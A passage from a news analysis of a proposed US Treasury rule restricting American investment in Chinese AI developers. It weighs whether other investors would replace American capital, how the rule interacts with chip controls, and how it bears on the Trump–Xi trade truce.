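More enforcement may follow. The Act provides for $150 million and makes it easier for the Treasury and Commerce departments to hire staff for the programme, according to Covington. The Treasury must also report its enforcement actions to Congress by June 2027 and every year after. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told the Associated Press that the changes would presumably "put more teeth" into the programme, though he called the proposal only the first step in a fairly long process.

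### Would other investors replace the Americans?

Supporters of the restrictions argue that investment can help China's armed forces. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up "military-relevant capabilities" just as a transfer of technology can. A developer with more money can hire better researchers, run more experiments and pay for Nvidia chips, which export controls have made expensive in China. If its models are useful for cyberattacks or planning operations, the army may eventually benefit.

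This is convincing as an argument about capital, but the Treasury controls only American capital. If a fund in Abu Dhabi, London or Shenzhen replaces one in California, the developer gets the same money and the main loser is the Californian fund. American business groups similarly worry that foreign companies will fill the gap when US firms pull back from China, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) commentary says restrictions might be sensible if partner countries joined in, but are "senseless" while the Trump administration avoids working with others.

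It is unclear how much American investment Chinese AI developers would have to replace. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, found in 2023 that American investors took part in about 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all investment in the sector. But that total includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same rounds, so the American share was lower, perhaps much lower. The figures also end more than three years before the outbound investment rule took effect, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for 2025 or 2026.

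The recent cases suggest that well-known Chinese developers do not need American investors. Zhipu received orders for far more shares than it offered without them, and Moonshot's summer funding round passed its target while American funds very probably could not take part directly. Probably no American venture capital firm could have offered Moonshot anything as useful as Alibaba's chips.

Some Chinese AI developers can also raise money in the Gulf. Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company, joined a funding round for Zhipu in 2024. But Gulf investors have to be careful, because their governments want American chips for their own data centres and Washington looks closely at Chinese connections, as it did with G42. A Saudi fund might decide against buying a stake in a company the White House has accused of theft. European funds have less to fear, but their American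 staff would have to stay out of any decision to invest.

The restrictions can still hurt Chinese companies. With fewer bidders, a company usually has to sell its shares at a lower price, so it gives up a larger stake to raise the same amount. A company seeking $5 billion may also find it harder than Zhipu did to manage without the world's largest pool of capital. Start-ups without famous founders or a backer like Alibaba could have the most trouble, and they are the ones the proposal would newly cut off.

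The proposed ban's effect also depends on the chip controls. If the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres works, Chinese developers will have less computing power to buy, and blocking American investors will matter less. On present evidence, the ban would probably slow the leading Chinese developers only slightly while other investors are this keen. If enthusiasm for AI shares fades, American money would be harder to replace.

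### The truce with Beijing

Rhodium Group reads the proposal as a sign that competition over technology will put "hard limits" on Trump's willingness to trade away security restrictions for deals with China. It notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could have done the minimum but chose unusually broad bans.

The proposal is decent evidence for that reading, but Congress had ordered the Treasury to write a rule, and Rhodium Group itself says that the Act forced the administration to review its policy. When free to choose, the administration has often avoided confrontation with China, as when it held back DeepSeek's blacklisting. A ban on private investment is also less provocative than a blacklisting, because it names no company and Americans bear part of the cost.

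Beijing does not appear to have responded directly to the proposal, but it had already tightened its own controls. On 1 June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published rules on investment abroad by Chinese companies in AI and other sensitive fields, according to FDD's *China Introduces New Outbound Investment Laws To Prevent U.S. Decoupling* (2026). FDD says the rules followed measures to keep AI workers from leaving the country, and sees both as part of Beijing's effort to build tools of economic pressure.

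Chinese founders who want American backing face restrictions from both governments. Moving to Singapore, as Manus did, has been the obvious way around the US rules. The Treasury's wider definition would make that move less useful, and China's rules make it harder to take money and staff out of the country. A Hong Kong listing is one of the few routes to American investors that both governments still allow.

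The final rule may depend partly on diplomacy. The trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping extended in September runs into January 2027, two months before the Treasury's deadline. The Act covers AI but lets the Treasury set the limits, so Bessent could bring back a computing threshold if the two governments needed a concession.
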